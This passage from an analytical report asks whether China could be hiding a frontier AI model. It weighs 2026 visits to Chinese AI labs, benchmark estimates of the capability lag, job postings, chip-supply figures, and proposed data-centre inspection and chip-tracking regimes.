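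A proof is excellent evidence of this kind. Readers can check every line without trusting the company, and a weak model could hardly have produced it. In the notation used for North Korea's centrifuges, f is the chance that a host without the capability could put on the same display. Here f is close to zero, unless people did more of the work than the company admitted. But the proof shows only the minimum the model can do. Readers don't learn how many problems the model failed to solve, what the attempt cost, or how long the company had had the model.

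Software repairs leave a similar trail. Anthropic's *2028* (2026) reports that Firefox's developers, with access to Mythos Preview, fixed more security bugs in one month than in all of 2025. A rival's intelligence service could have noticed the surge even if Anthropic had said nothing about its cause.

The public gets fewer details about the most dangerous results. On 2 December 2026 the NSA urged operators of sensitive networks to move to newer encryption immediately, after AI companies had privately reported previously unknown weaknesses in current systems. An official would not name the companies, and outsiders could not tell how serious the findings were, according to Hindustan Times' *NSA Urges Immediate Cryptographic Upgrade, Citing AI and Quantum Advances*. Three days later OpenAI and Anthropic confirmed in a joint statement that, while testing unreleased models, each had separately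 found weaknesses in the mathematics behind some of the cryptography that protects the internet. They said there was no immediate threat to the public, but they did not identify the algorithms and withheld their methods and the exact dates of discovery.

Nobody outside the companies can check this claim the way mathematicians checked the unit distance proof, but the companies' actions support it. Both moved up the replacement of their own encryption by several years, to the first half of 2027, which would be expensive to do just for show. The New York Times reported that the NSA had also asked them to suspend their cryptographic research, according to AFP's *Anthropic, OpenAI find cryptography 'weaknesses' but rule out immediate threat* (2026).

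Anthropic held back the discoveries that affect encryption already in use, but in July it had published full papers on two other cryptographic findings by its models, including an attack on a proposed signature scheme called HAWK. If other laboratories do the same, the public record will be least complete where the models are most powerful, and a Chinese analyst who relied on it would underestimate the United States.

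### Is China's best "behind the curtain"?

Some Americans suspect that China is hiding its strength in AI. In May 2025 Michael Kuiken, a member of the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission, which advises Congress, told an audience in Washington, "I assume that their best is behind the curtain." The Washington Times (2025) quotes him adding, "We should assume that at all times." DeepSeek had surprised many Americans a few months earlier. The commission had asked Congress to fund an AI effort on the scale of the Manhattan Project, and a hidden Chinese lead would strengthen the case for it.

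China has run strategic projects in secret. Its nuclear and satellite programmes were highly classified at first, and under Mao the state built secret cities for the defence industry, according to ChinaTalk's *China's Mythos Moment* (July 2026). An AI model would be easier to hide than a city, because satellites can photograph a data centre but can't show which chips are inside or what those chips are doing.

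Four of the newsletter's writers estimated how Beijing would handle the first Chinese model as capable as Mythos. Three put the chance that the state would withhold it indefinitely at 10%, 15% and 20%. The fourth, Irene Zhang, considered this the most likely outcome, at 45%, and added that outsiders would never find out. These are guesses about how China would handle a future model, not estimates of the chance that it is already ahead.

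The main reason to doubt that China is hiding more advanced work is its shortage of chips. Anthropic cites an analysis that Huawei would produce about 4% as much computing power as Nvidia in 2026 and 2% in 2027. It also argues that clever methods can't make up the difference, because developers find them by running experiments, which take chips too. Anthropic competes with Chinese developers and wants tighter export controls, so it has an interest in saying that the controls work. Executives at Chinese laboratories, who want to buy the chips, also complain of scarcity, while Chinese officials and state media tend to call the controls futile. A secret project would have to take its chips from companies that already have too few, unless China has far more computing power than analysts have counted, perhaps at hidden sites.

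Chinese developers also have strong reasons to release what they build. Three leading developers, Zhipu, DeepSeek and Moonshot, need income to pay for research, and several of their leaders believe in open models on principle. In July 2026 Moonshot released Kimi K3, a powerful open model, with no visible interference from regulators. But these incentives may be weakening. Anthropic notes that Chinese companies have begun to keep their best models proprietary, and Reuters reported that month that regulators were considering limits on foreign access. Outsiders can still test a closed model if a company sells access to it, but a state laboratory would not let them test its models.

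A secret project would need people as well. China has a limited number of top AI researchers. Most of them know one another, and many have worked abroad, so if some dropped out of public view, that could be a clue. In 1942 the Soviet physicist Georgy Flyorov noticed that American physicists had stopped publishing on nuclear fission, and he warned Stalin that they were probably working on a bomb.

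### What could count against a hidden lead?

If someone believes that a hidden Chinese model would leave no trace, they must treat any evidence as equally likely whether or not the model exists, which is a likelihood ratio of 1. No evidence can then count for or against its existence, so the surprise over DeepSeek would be no reason to believe that such a model exists.

The belief that China is secretly ahead can be tested if its holder says what China would then do differently. It would presumably use the model, so outsiders could look for cyberattacks of unexplained skill or sudden advances in chip design. It would have less need to copy American models, yet Anthropic accuses Chinese laboratories of distilling them on a large scale. Chinese engineers might also complain less, but at an industry event in Shanghai in December 2026 Chen Libo, a cybersecurity engineer, said Chinese models still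 needed to catch up on complex tasks such as finding bugs in mature software, according to Global Times' *AI turns flaw-hunting into a contest over national data security*.

None of these signs is strong. A commercial laboratory may copy American models because it doesn't know of a better one in a military institute, and a modest remark in a state newspaper may be sincere or convenient. Together, the signs are still some evidence against a superior hidden model. If an analyst puts the chance of such a model at 10%, and it would have a 60% chance of leaving a noticeable trace within a year, a year without traces lowers the estimate to about 4%. If the chance of a trace is only 20%, the estimate falls to about 8%. No evidence would change the estimate of an analyst who began at 100%.

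If a Chinese model had secretly been ahead of the American frontier when Kuiken spoke, it could have helped to train its successors, and some of that gain should have reached public products in the eighteen months since. Yet released Chinese models are still behind. GCHQ's secret work took much longer to become public, but GCHQ had no customers waiting for a better product.

Kuiken may have meant his assumption as a rule for planning, since a government can prepare for the worst without believing it likely. The rule works for defending networks or protecting model weights, but it works badly for deciding how far to slow down. Anyone who always assumes that China is ahead has already set L at zero or below, so no inspector's report could justify even a month's pause. Kuiken concluded that America should be racing constantly. Chinese planners could adopt the same rule about the United States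 with better grounds, since American companies have announced that their best models are not for sale.

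## What did visits to Chinese AI laboratories in 2026 establish?

A group of American and British writers and researchers spent nine days in late April and early May 2026 visiting companies in Beijing, Hangzhou, Shanghai and Shenzhen to meet the people building China's AI. SAIL Media organised the trip, and several of the visitors published accounts of it within weeks. When the trip took place, some in Washington assumed that China kept its best AI hidden.

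### Nine days in four cities

The group included people who build models and people who study China. Nathan Lambert, who works on open models at the American institute Ai2, wrote *Notes from inside China's AI labs* for Interconnects. Kevin Xu described the trip in the newsletter Interconnected. Alex Colville, a British researcher then at the China Media Project, wrote *Notes from a Trip to China's AI Labs* for China Chatbot. Afra Wang, the only member who had grown up in China, wrote *Mandate of AI* (2026). *Eight Days in China* (White, 2026), by an executive of the Linux Foundation, is the most detailed account.

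Xu estimates that the group spoke to researchers from about 85% of China's leading laboratories. These included DeepSeek, Moonshot, Z.ai (also known as Zhipu), MiniMax, 01.ai and ByteDance's Seed division, along with the AI teams of Alibaba, Ant Group and Xiaomi. The group had little time with each laboratory; Lambert visited five companies and a university in Beijing in 36 hours.

Some hosts met the visitors in large conference rooms, where Xu felt the group looked like foreign dignitaries. Others ordered pizza or took the group to dinner, and a few researchers met them in hotel lobbies. White, who already knew people at DeepSeek, had dinner with staff in Beijing and coffee with others in Hangzhou. The informal meetings mattered because the conference rooms were unsuitable for sensitive questions. Colville learned only from a late-night conversation how the internet regulator was treating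 AI companies.

The hosts controlled the rooms and most of the introductions, as on a scripted visit. But the visitors had asked to meet core researchers and mostly did. Lambert and a colleague, Florian Brand, knew enough to question these researchers as equals.

### What they saw and what they heard

The visitors toured offices and showrooms and met staff. White puts the researchers' average age at about 25, and many were doctoral students on internships of a year or more, with the same access to data and chips as permanent staff. None of the five accounts describes entering a data centre, watching a training run or trying an unreleased model. Nearly everything the group learned about chips and methods came from conversation.

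The hosts agreed with one another about chips. Lambert reports that a lack of Nvidia chips was holding everyone back and that the laboratories would obviously buy more if they could. Several hosts praised Huawei's chips for inference (running a finished model), but not for training. One founder told Wang that companies have to purchase Huawei chips, then added, "But we don't use Huawei chips." Xu heard that some laboratories use 60% of their compute for research experiments and 20% each for pre-training and post-training. When the visitors told one host roughly how many chips OpenAI has per researcher, the Chinese researchers were astonished.

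Some of the reported details seem to conflict. White says that about 80% of Z.ai's chips are Nvidia and 20% are Huawei, with the Huawei chips mainly used for inference. White also says that Z.ai trained GLM-5, a model with 744 billion parameters, entirely on Huawei chips. Both statements could be true if GLM-5 was an exception, but a visitor who had seen no chips could not check either. The group also did not ask whether the laboratories used smuggled chips. Xu explains that they "had no interest in being naughty guests".

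The visitors also kept hearing about Claude Code, Anthropic's programming tool. It is officially unavailable in China, but Lambert writes that every developer who discussed tools mentioned building with Claude, even those who also used their own company's tools. White heard Claude Code praised unprompted at several laboratories and over meals. Colville met a technician who wrote his instructions to it in English rather than Chinese.

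The visitors thought Chinese models were some months behind, but they had not worked this out from the visits and could not have measured the lag in meetings. Lambert mentions a lag of three to nine months while asking whether it will last. Wang cites Epoch AI's estimate of seven months and suspects the gap is widening.

#### Colville's caveats

Colville warns that the sources at each laboratory were "doing their best to make a favorable impression". The group usually met only a few people at each company and could not tell whether they were typical. The hosts also had something to gain from the trip. The Beijing News reported that it had shown international experts that China was capable of breakthroughs. The newspaper quoted an anonymous source who called the trip a good opportunity to spread the influence of Chinese models overseas and hoped that companies such as Apple and Walmart would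 notice them.

That motive makes the hosts' admissions of weakness somewhat more believable. Even the anonymous source, who boasted of having more practical experience than the visitors, made an exception for OpenAI and Anthropic. Complaints about chips are weaker evidence, because a company that wants Washington to relax its export controls benefits from complaining.

The tour also appears to have missed rivalry between the laboratories, which the hosts had little reason to hide. Lambert concluded that Chinese laboratories were an ecosystem rather than "battling tribes". A reader who claimed to work at one of them, commenting on the Interconnects article, replied that the rivalry was real and that Lambert had probably not seen it because people "did not want to show it to a visitor". If expert visitors can miss such a rivalry over nine days, they could also miss a secret project.

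Members of the group brought back opposite impressions. White concluded that talented researchers were increasingly staying in China or returning to it, while a founder told Wang that the best were still leaving. White saw about six engineers at their desks on a holiday weekend and called the long hours of Chinese laboratories a myth, but Xu met researchers working overtime through a national holiday.

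### The companies that declined

In July, the US-China Economic and Security Review Commission (USCC) sent a delegation to Beijing, Hangzhou and Shanghai, its first official trip to China since 2019. The delegation met Chinese officials, think tanks and some businesses, but failed to get many of the other meetings it wanted, including with leading technology companies. The vice chair, Mike Kuiken, who had assumed a year earlier that China was hiding its best AI, called that failure "itself a data point" in USCC's *U.S.-China Commission Returns from Fact-Finding Trip to China* (2026). World Journal's *美國會鷹派代表團隔7年訪中吃閉門羹 科技巨頭集體拒見* reports that Huawei, Tencent, Alibaba, Baidu and DeepSeek were among those that politely declined.

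The companies had ordinary reasons to refuse. The commission's reports have helped bring about tighter chip controls and more sanctions on Chinese firms. David Zhang of the consultancy Trivium China, cited in World Journal, said companies expected the commission to quote them out of context, which would supply grounds for further restrictions. The commission had nothing to offer in return because it can't relax any controls. The timing was also poor, since the United States was then accusing Moonshot of misusing Anthropic's models. Analysts cited in *Chinese tech firms’ ‘snub’ to US Congress advisers highlights growing AI caution* (Razdan, 2026) saw a wider shift in which Beijing was becoming more selective about whom it talks to on AI.

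The strength of Kuiken's data point depends on how often a company with nothing to hide would refuse. Suppose there is a 10% chance that a company is hiding a model better than America's best, and that such a company would refuse the commission 95% of the time. If ordinary companies would refuse 85% of the time, a refusal raises the estimate only to 11%. If they would refuse 20% of the time, a refusal raises the estimate to about 35%.

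The first case looks much closer to the truth, because the same companies have admitted other visitors. DeepSeek and Alibaba had both received the writers in the spring. About a month after the commission's trip, Senator Steve Daines visited technology companies in Hangzhou and Guangzhou, according to CSIS's *The Decline of China and Taiwan Codels*. If the July refusals are evidence of a hidden model, the spring invitations must be evidence against one. Both are weak evidence about the models and better evidence of what the companies thought of their guests.

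### Tests of released models

Anyone can test a released model without meeting its developer. The US government's Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI, 2026) downloaded DeepSeek's V4 Pro, which came out just as the tour was beginning, and ran it on rented chips. It concluded that the model was about eight months behind the American frontier.

CAISI scores models with a method taken from school examinations. It assigns each model an ability θ and each question a difficulty δ, and assumes that the chance of a correct answer is 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(θ − δ)). Software then finds the abilities and difficulties that best fit the results, here from 35 models on 16 benchmarks. On a scale where every 400 points multiplies the odds of success by ten, DeepSeek's model scored 800 and OpenAI's GPT-5.5 scored 1,260, so GPT-5.5's odds of answering any given question correctly are about 14 times as high.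 CAISI converts a model's score into a lag by looking at how long ago American models reached that score.

DeepSeek's own published results implied a lag of only about two months. The difference comes largely from the choice of tests. On three mathematics competitions, DeepSeek's model solved 96% or 97% of the problems and GPT-5.5 solved between 96% and 100%, so those tests could hardly separate them. On PortBench, a programming test that CAISI keeps private, DeepSeek's model scored 44% and GPT-5.5 scored 78%. Developers can tune a model to public tests or accidentally train it on text that contains the answers, but they can't do either with questions they have never seen. CAISI is part of a government that wants to know its chip controls are working, which is a reason for some caution, though it chose its tests before it saw the results.

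The same pattern appears across many models. *How far behind are open models?*, an analysis of 17 benchmarks, puts open models eight to ten months behind the best closed ones on private tests and four to six months behind on public ones. Epoch AI, using its own capability index, had earlier estimated an average lag of three months.

Stanford University's AI Index for 2026 went further and said the gap had "effectively closed", with the best American model ahead by 2.7% in March, as MeriTalk (2026) reported. The figure appears to come from Arena, a website where people compare two anonymous answers and vote for the better one. The Next Web (2026) gives the scores as 1,503 for Anthropic's model and 1,464 for ByteDance's. Dividing one by the other gives 2.7%, but the scale's zero point is arbitrary, so the percentage means very little. A lead of 39 points means that voters would prefer the American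 model about 56% of the time. That is a small gap in how much people like the answers, and a model can please voters almost as often as its rival but still fail at long programming tasks that the rival completes.

| Estimate | What it compares | Lag |
|---|---|---|
| CAISI, May 2026 | DeepSeek V4 Pro with American models, partly on private tests | About 8 months |
| DeepSeek's own results, as read by CAISI | The same model, on tests DeepSeek chose | About 2 months |
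| *How far behind are open models?*, private tests | Open and closed models | 8–10 months |
| *How far behind are open models?*, public tests | Open and closed models | 4–6 months |
| Epoch AI, earlier estimate | Open and closed models, on one index | 3 months |
| Stanford AI Index, from MeriTalk | Best American and Chinese models in users' votes | "Effectively closed" |

Moonshot's Kimi K3 reopened the argument in July. It beat OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol on 19 of the 35 benchmarks Moonshot published and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 on 12, according to *Have Chinese AI Models Caught Up to the US Frontier?* (2026). Government testers in Britain and the United States found a wider gap in hacking, according to *UK AISI / CAISI Preliminary Assessment of Kimi K3's Cyber Capabilities* (2026). In their simulated 32-step attack on a company network, Kimi K3 reached step 17 on average, and the best American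 models reached 28.5. In 41 attempts to exploit flaws in the engine that runs web code in the Chrome browser, Kimi K3 never gained full control, while the best American models did so 20 times on average. Kimi K3 still did better than any earlier open model, and it completed the whole network attack once in ten tries.

These test results are far better evidence of a lag than anything the visitors heard, but like all such tests, they don't cover models kept from outsiders. White reports that most Chinese laboratories now give away their good models and sell access to their best ones, which testers can still use.

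### Job advertisements and chips

Job advertisements are another source that researchers can study without an invitation from a laboratory. Wu, Denain and Ho (2026) of Epoch AI, in *What we learned from 1,604 Chinese AI job postings*, went through the vacancies at DeepSeek, MiniMax, Moonshot, Z.ai, ByteDance and Alibaba in June. A company can exaggerate its strengths in an advertisement, but if it misdescribes the work it will hire the wrong people.

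The job advertisements support much of what the visitors heard. ByteDance sought an engineer to speed up its models using Nvidia's software, as well as people who knew Huawei's chips. Z.ai said it had trained an image model entirely on Chinese chips, but that model has only 16 billion parameters. The researchers' best guess is that Chinese laboratories often use domestic chips for inference but rarely to pre-train large models. This fits the founder's remark to Wang better than it fits White's account of GLM-5. The advertisements also support the visitors' reports that the staff are young. Chinese laboratories asked for an average of 1.6 years' experience, compared with 5.5 at American ones, though some of the difference comes from counting campus recruitment as requiring no experience.

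The job advertisements also point to places the tour did not visit. DeepSeek was hiring for a data centre in Inner Mongolia, hundreds of kilometres from the offices where its staff received visitors, and MiniMax and Moonshot were recruiting people to help build or procure their own data centres. The advertisements gave no figures for any company's compute, and Wu and colleagues found nothing in them about renting chips abroad. Several laboratories did, however, tell White and the other visitors that they ran a good part of their training in Singapore and elsewhere, where they can still get the best chips, and they treated this as ordinary planning.

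Estimates of chip supply also put China well behind. One member of the tour returned with an estimate, linked by Interconnected, that OpenAI alone has about as much compute as the whole Chinese AI industry. This fits the ninefold American advantage that Parrack cites if OpenAI holds about a ninth of American compute. Both figures could be too high if they leave out the chips that Chinese companies use abroad. The shortage may also hurt less than it did. Asia Society's *Reporting Back from WAIC 2026* (2026), an account of visits around a Shanghai conference in July, calls it "a managed condition rather than a crisis", though one of its burdens is the engineering time spent adapting models to Chinese chips.

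Former staff can speak more freely than current ones. Zhang Chi worked at ByteDance's Seed division from 2025 to 2026 before moving to Peking University. In Into Asia's *A Year Inside ByteDance's AI Lab*, Zhang describes the shortcuts Chinese laboratories take to catch up, says that Claude Code is used everywhere, and argues that the gap with the leading American laboratories is widening.

### How independent is the evidence?

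The agreement among so many sources that China is behind and short of chips is weaker evidence than it can seem, because the five accounts of the tour describe the same trip and many of the same conversations. The writers also helped one another. Wang commented on Colville's draft, Xu reminded Colville of what someone had said in a crucial conversation, and Lambert read Wang's draft. A mistaken impression could easily have passed from one account to another.

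The agreement on the lag is partly circular. The visitors took their figures from published comparisons of models, so their view that China is months behind is largely the same evidence as the benchmarks. The hosts drew on such comparisons too. A researcher told Colville that the laboratory judged new models by Western evaluators because people did not consider Chinese benchmarks reliable, and named three, including Lambert's own publication, Interconnects. When Chinese researchers told Lambert's group how they compared with America, they may have been repeating what Lambert had written.

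The evidence on Nvidia chips is easier to interpret. The hosts were speaking to influential foreigners and the advertisements were aimed at job applicants, so a company would have needed separate reasons to mislead each audience in the same way. But the same companies produced both kinds of evidence, and neither shows what a state laboratory has. CAISI's tests are the most independent evidence, since its staff ran DeepSeek's model themselves and no one at DeepSeek could affect the result.

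### Which claims do the visits support?

The staff's reliance on Claude is the tour's best evidence for the site claim, that nothing at a given laboratory is at the frontier. A company that had secretly built a better programming model would want its own engineers to use it. If there is a one in five chance that such a company's staff would still rely on Claude, and a nine in ten chance that the staff of a company without one would, the likelihood ratio is 4.5, and an estimate of 20% that the company has a better model falls to about 5%. The figures are guesses, but a thorough inspection with an 81% chance of detection would lower the estimate by a similar amount. Reliance on Claude is also hard to stage across many companies, it was awkward to admit, and Zhang confirms it from outside the tour.

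The evidence supports a narrow version of the claim. It concerns programming at the companies the group visited in the spring of 2026, and the staff may not have known about a small closed project at their own company. Relying on Claude is also a sign that a company is behind the American models on sale, but it does not show how far behind.

The tour provided far too little evidence to support the claim that China has no frontier model. The visitors went to commercial companies and a university, but did not see any military institutes, state laboratories or the data centres in China and Singapore where the models train. Xu's 85% is a share of the known leading laboratories, so it would not account for a covert project. Chip supply and the tests are better evidence for the claim, and neither depends on the visits.

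The visitors collected useful material about chips, staff and working methods for assessing the capacity claim, which Amodei's proposal depends on, but they drew opposite forecasts from it. One participant's article reported that compute shortages were holding Chinese AI back, and another's argued that American sanctions had created America's toughest competitor. White thinks the controls have failed, because scarcity has forced the laboratories to become more efficient and helped domestic chipmakers grow.

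The Moonshot visits show how quickly such material goes out of date. White found Moonshot's engineers quiet after releasing a model of about a trillion parameters, and already focused on what came next. About ten weeks later, the company announced Kimi K3, which is nearly three times as large. Moonshot was very probably preparing K3 during the visits, but none of the five accounts mentions it.

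## Could inspections of data centres rule out a hidden frontier model?

The writers who toured Chinese laboratories in 2026 learned about chips mainly by asking. Inspectors testing the claim that no frontier model exists anywhere under Chinese control could learn more by finding and counting the chips.

Chips are the easiest ingredient of a model to count. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) also considers electricity, data and algorithms, but electricity has too many other uses, and data and algorithms take up too little space. It defines large-scale AI work as running thousands of high-end chips for months. By early 2025, leading developers were nearing hundreds of thousands of chips.

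That many chips need a great deal of power and cooling, and few companies can make them. According to *How to Catch a GPU*, TSMC of Taiwan makes almost all advanced processors, three companies make the fast memory that goes with them, and only ASML makes EUV machines. A microbiologist can keep a vial in a freezer without depending on such conspicuous suppliers.

### Counting from the factory

The count starts with every AI chip that factories have made. Inspectors subtract the chips that owners have scrapped and the chips they find at declared sites:

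missing chips = chips made − chips scrapped − chips found at declared sites

The number of missing chips is an upper limit on what a covert project could be using, since some of them will be in warehouses or universities. It is also a small difference between two large numbers, like the output of South Africa's enrichment plant. The world has about 20.2 million frontier AI chips, so a 1% error in that total would change the number of missing chips by about 200,000.

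It is much easier to find out who owns a chip than where it is. Researchers know who owns most of the world's chips but have located only about 3 million of them, partly because they looked only for large sites. Five American companies own about 71% of the world's AI compute, according to Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI*. Chinese inspectors would therefore have an easier job counting American chips than American inspectors would have counting Chinese ones.

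*Mechanisms to Verify International Agreements About AI Development* (Scher and Thiergart, 2024) recommends tracking chips rather than searching for secret data centres, because the chip supply chain is narrow, hidden buildings may be hard to find, and developers are learning to spread one training run over several sites. Inspectors could start immediately by visiting data centres, counting the chips and installing cameras that would show if any were removed.

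Future chips could also report their own location. A chip would answer signals from servers around the world, and because no signal travels faster than light, a reply within 10 milliseconds would prove the chip was within 1,500 kilometres of the server. This works only if nobody can extract the secret key with which the chip signs its replies, which probably requires better security than chips have now.

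Outsiders have no such access to China, so they have to estimate its compute. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* adds up chip shipments, reported smuggling, domestic production and the use of Western cloud services, and estimates a total of about 2.7 million H100 equivalents (H100e). A second ChinaTalk analyst, who had not seen that figure, estimated 2.8 million from the compute that Chinese AI services need. The agreement is encouraging, though the second analyst warns that both estimates could be wrong by similar amounts. The unit is also approximate. Epoch AI's *AI Chip Users Documentation* converts chips into H100e by their rated speed, which leaves out memory and the links between chips, both of which matter in training.

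Smuggling makes China's total compute especially uncertain. Epoch AI's *Diversion and resale* (2026) estimates that smugglers had brought between 290,000 and 1.6 million H100e into China by the end of 2025. The median, 660,000, is about a third of the country's compute. Indictments and press investigations cover nearly 300,000 H100e. Trade records also hint at smuggling, since China recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024–25 while Malaysia recorded only $0.6 billion of server exports to China.

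These figures imply that China had about 1.3 million H100e that it bought legally or made itself. If Chinese officials declared 1.6 million in total and inspectors found them all, anywhere from almost none to 1.3 million more could still be undeclared, depending on how many had been smuggled in.

A national total of chips also doesn't show what any one developer can do. CSIS's *Securing the AGI Laurel* estimates that the United States had 14.3 million AI accelerators at the end of 2025 and China 4.6 million, but argues that the decisive question is whether China can concentrate enough of its chips in one laboratory. A million missing chips scattered among hundreds of small firms would be much less worrying than 200,000 held by one organisation.

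### Searching for the missing chips

*Verification methods for international AI agreements* (Wasil, Reed and colleagues, 2024) sorts ten methods by the cooperation they require. National technical means require none, inspections require access, and some checks require agreements about the hardware. Without an inspection agreement, the United States can use only national technical means to monitor China. IFP, an American think tank, has recommended that intelligence agencies develop their own ways of monitoring AI compute.

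From above, a large data centre stands out because it has far more cooling than an ordinary building of its size. A site with 10,000 H100s draws about 10 megawatts and sheds the heat through rows of cooling towers or large chillers, although the chips fit in a building of about 2,000 square metres. Only 3% of American commercial buildings below 18,500 square metres have a cooling tower. *How to Catch a GPU* shows that smaller sites look much more like ordinary buildings.

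| Size of site | Power | Cooling | How it looks from above |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100,000 H100e | About 100 MW | Very large plant | Hard to hide |
| 10,000 H100e | About 10 MW | Cooling towers or large chillers | Satellites can usually pick it out |
| 1,000 H100e | About 1 MW | Air-cooled chillers | Like a hospital, hotel or supermarket |
| 100 H100e | About 100 kW | A few air-conditioning units | Like any small business; fits in a 12-metre container |

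The evidence for the 10-megawatt limit is thin. The limit comes from researcher Joshua Clymer's program for recognising data centres in satellite images. The program found every site in its sample above 10 megawatts and missed all the smaller ones, of which there were only four. *An International Agreement to Prevent the Premature Creation of Artificial Superintelligence* (2025), a draft treaty, gives similar figures. Intelligence agencies may do better than these figures suggest, but a site will be harder to find if its host conceals it. *How to Catch a GPU* concludes that nobody could rule out a concealed site of between 10,000 and 100,000 H100e.

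Electricity records can narrow the search because a data centre draws nearly the same power day and night, while most commercial buildings use much less after hours. But smelters, paper mills and cryptocurrency mines also run around the clock. Inspectors also need the electricity company's help, which a government with a covert project could block.

If satellites and electricity records each missed half of all hidden sites, and their misses were independent, a quarter of the sites would escape both. But a host that tries to defeat one method will probably try to defeat the other. As with the two beacons on the Air France aircraft, the misses could then be linked, and the share of sites escaping both could be closer to half.

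Suppliers can help too, because data centres need many specialised parts besides chips. Visits to suspect sites come last, once their locations are known from other sources. Baker and colleagues suggest borrowing a practice from nuclear inspectors, who compare a plant with its plans during construction so that the owner cannot add a secret room. They treat inspections, satellite images and supplier records only as supplements, because a determined state could evade each of them. Evasion risks exposure, however, because every unusual building needs more contractors, any of whom might talk.

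Inspectors who want to rule out smaller training runs must find smaller sites. *How to Catch a GPU* compares treaty proposals, two of which limit training to 10^27 operations. If an H100 chip runs at a fifth of its rated speed of 1,979 trillion operations a second, a site with 100,000 of them would take about ten months to reach that limit, and a site with 10,000 would take eight years. Inspectors enforcing that limit could therefore concentrate on large sites, which satellites have a fair chance of seeing.

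The draft treaty sets its limit a thousand times lower, at 10^24 operations. A site with 10,000 H100s would exceed that in three days, and a container with 100 would exceed it in ten months, undetected by satellites. The treaty would therefore require monitoring of any group of more than 16 H100s, which inspectors could do only by tracking the chips themselves. Ruling out a frontier model trained from scratch should be easier, because training one takes far more chips than a container holds.

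### What are the declared chips doing?

Even if the search succeeds and every Chinese chip is at a declared site, a frontier model could still be training at one of them. A visitor to a data hall sees the same rows of cabinets and hears the same fans whether the chips are training a model, answering customers' questions or forecasting the weather.

At a declared site, inspectors have to establish that the operator has described its work accurately and that no other work is running alongside it. Baker and colleagues point out that a cheating host will choose the form of cheating inspectors are least likely to detect, so a set of checks is only about as good as its weakest part.

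Inspectors could test the description by re-running parts of the work. The operator would hand over a protected record of its code, its data and the model weights at various stages. Inspectors would choose stretches at random, repeat them on computers that both sides trust, and compare the results. If 5% of the record was false and re-running a false stretch always exposed it, 60 re-runs would have a 95% chance of finding at least one. However, an operator might construct a false record that passes the test, which would lower that chance. Researchers are still working on ways to detect such records.

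To look for undeclared work, inspectors could compare the declared work with the total the chips could have done. A site with 100,000 chips has 72 million chip-hours in a 30-day month. If power meters can measure chip use only to within 5%, the operator could hide 3.6 million chip-hours, equal to 5,000 chips running all month. Baker and colleagues' definition would count that as large-scale use.

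Scher and Thiergart favour a cruder method that doesn't require reading any code. Chips that train a model together must constantly exchange large amounts of data, whereas chips that answer users' questions mostly send out short text. Inspectors could divide a data centre into groups of, say, 128 chips, with fast links inside each group and very slow links to everything else. The groups could still serve customers but could not efficiently work together on one large training run. However, the method targets pre-training and may be less useful against post-training, which now takes more of the leading developers' compute. Much of post-training consists of running a model many times and learning from the results, which looks more like serving customers.

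Baker and colleagues propose six largely independent layers of checks, any of which could in principle verify an agreement by itself.

| Layer | What it would do | Readiness |
|---|---|---|
| Security features inside chips | Chips sign a record of the work they did | Existing features have weak security; new chips may be necessary |
| Network taps | Devices sample the data passing between chips | The strongest versions require redesigned hardware |
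| Sensors | Meters compare power use with the declared work | Analysis methods and trusted computers still need development |
| Whistleblower programmes | Staff report violations in confidence | Could start soon; depends on the loyalty of those involved |
| Interviews | Inspectors look for inconsistent accounts | Could start soon; depends on how well people lie |
| National intelligence | Agencies use spies and intercepted signals | Already exists; effectiveness unclear |

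The three technical layers were not ready when Baker and colleagues wrote, and the team expected hosts to be able to get round them unless substantial further research was done. Chip security has a poor record. Intel counted 55 weaknesses discovered in 2024 in its own and AMD's technology for protecting computations. Replacing four million H100s that turned out to be insecure would cost about $120 billion at $30,000 each.

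Scher and Thiergart likewise thought that most of the mechanisms they surveyed needed years of development, though one kind of secure add-on device might be ready for existing chips in under two years. They were more optimistic about what physical access can achieve in the meantime. Inspectors can do without some of the missing technology if they may stay on site, install cameras and require an operator to switch off chips whose work it cannot explain.

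By mid-2026 several groups were building such tools, but nobody had tested them against a capable opponent. Amodo's *AI Verification is needed for the US & China to pace AI development* calls for a red team that would try to defeat the checks, control its own tests and be required to publish failures.

### How much could a state hide?

The AI Futures Project, a research group, has made the most detailed estimate of what inspectors would miss. In its scenario *AI 2040: Plan A*, published in July 2026, the United States and China jointly control the supply of new chips, locate the existing ones and move nearly all of them to data centres that both sides inspect. *Introducing Plan A* (Astral Codex Ten, 2026), by Scott Alexander, who wrote parts of the scenario, reports that the group expects the two countries to locate 98.5% of existing chips from customer records and the size of the largest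 sites.

The plan's supplement on covert projects estimates that, with a competent effort to divert chips starting a year before the deal, China could obtain between 0.1% and 1.4% of the world's AI compute (an 80% interval) without giving the United States unambiguous evidence of cheating. The estimate assumes that American officials carry out the plan competently.

In the scenario, the world has about 200 million H100e at the start of 2029, so 0.1% is 200,000 H100e and 1.4% is 2.8 million. The group's median at one point was 1.5 million, or 0.75%, before allowing for the chance that someone would discover the project later. That is a small share of the world's compute, but it is more than half of all the compute that ChinaTalk's analysts attribute to China in 2026.

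A stock of that size would be hard to hide. A covert project with 1.5 million H100e would need at least 150 sites to keep each one below 10,000. If each site had an independent 2% chance of discovery, the chance that all 150 went undiscovered would be 0.98^150, or about 5%. The real chance would be higher because the sites would share one organisation and its security, though a single defector could also expose many of them.

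The AI Futures Project argues that a project inspectors missed would be slow, not that inspectors would find everything. In the branch of the scenario that includes a covert project, that project has the equivalent of about 500,000 H100 chips, while open developers have about 100 million for research, 200 times as many. The group expects new ideas, but not chips, to leak to the covert project, so the plan holds back new algorithms and lets progress come mainly from more compute. Alexander reports the group's conclusion that a project with the missing 1.5% of chips would need more than a decade to reach an "intelligence explosion", in which AI systems rapidly design better successors.

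This claim about capacity depends on a model of AI progress that nobody has been able to test. The group says its members disagreed about covert projects while writing and remain very uncertain. A slow covert project could also catch up eventually, since the plan holds open developers at a fixed level of capability for years. The group responds that better tools, including reliable lie detectors, would make it very confident by 2040 that no covert project existed. It thinks inspectors would probably find one even without those tools, but is less sure.

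In *AI 2040 Mistakes Technical Legibility for Political Feasibility*, Friedman objects that the plan depends on mechanisms that do not exist. The group concedes in its assessment that core work on physical inspection, secure reporting and large-scale monitoring has not started or is behind schedule. Friedman adds that each side would still have to trust the other to declare its chips honestly at the start and not to use inspections for spying. Alexander thinks the necessary technology could be ready in one or two years.

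### Objections to counting chips

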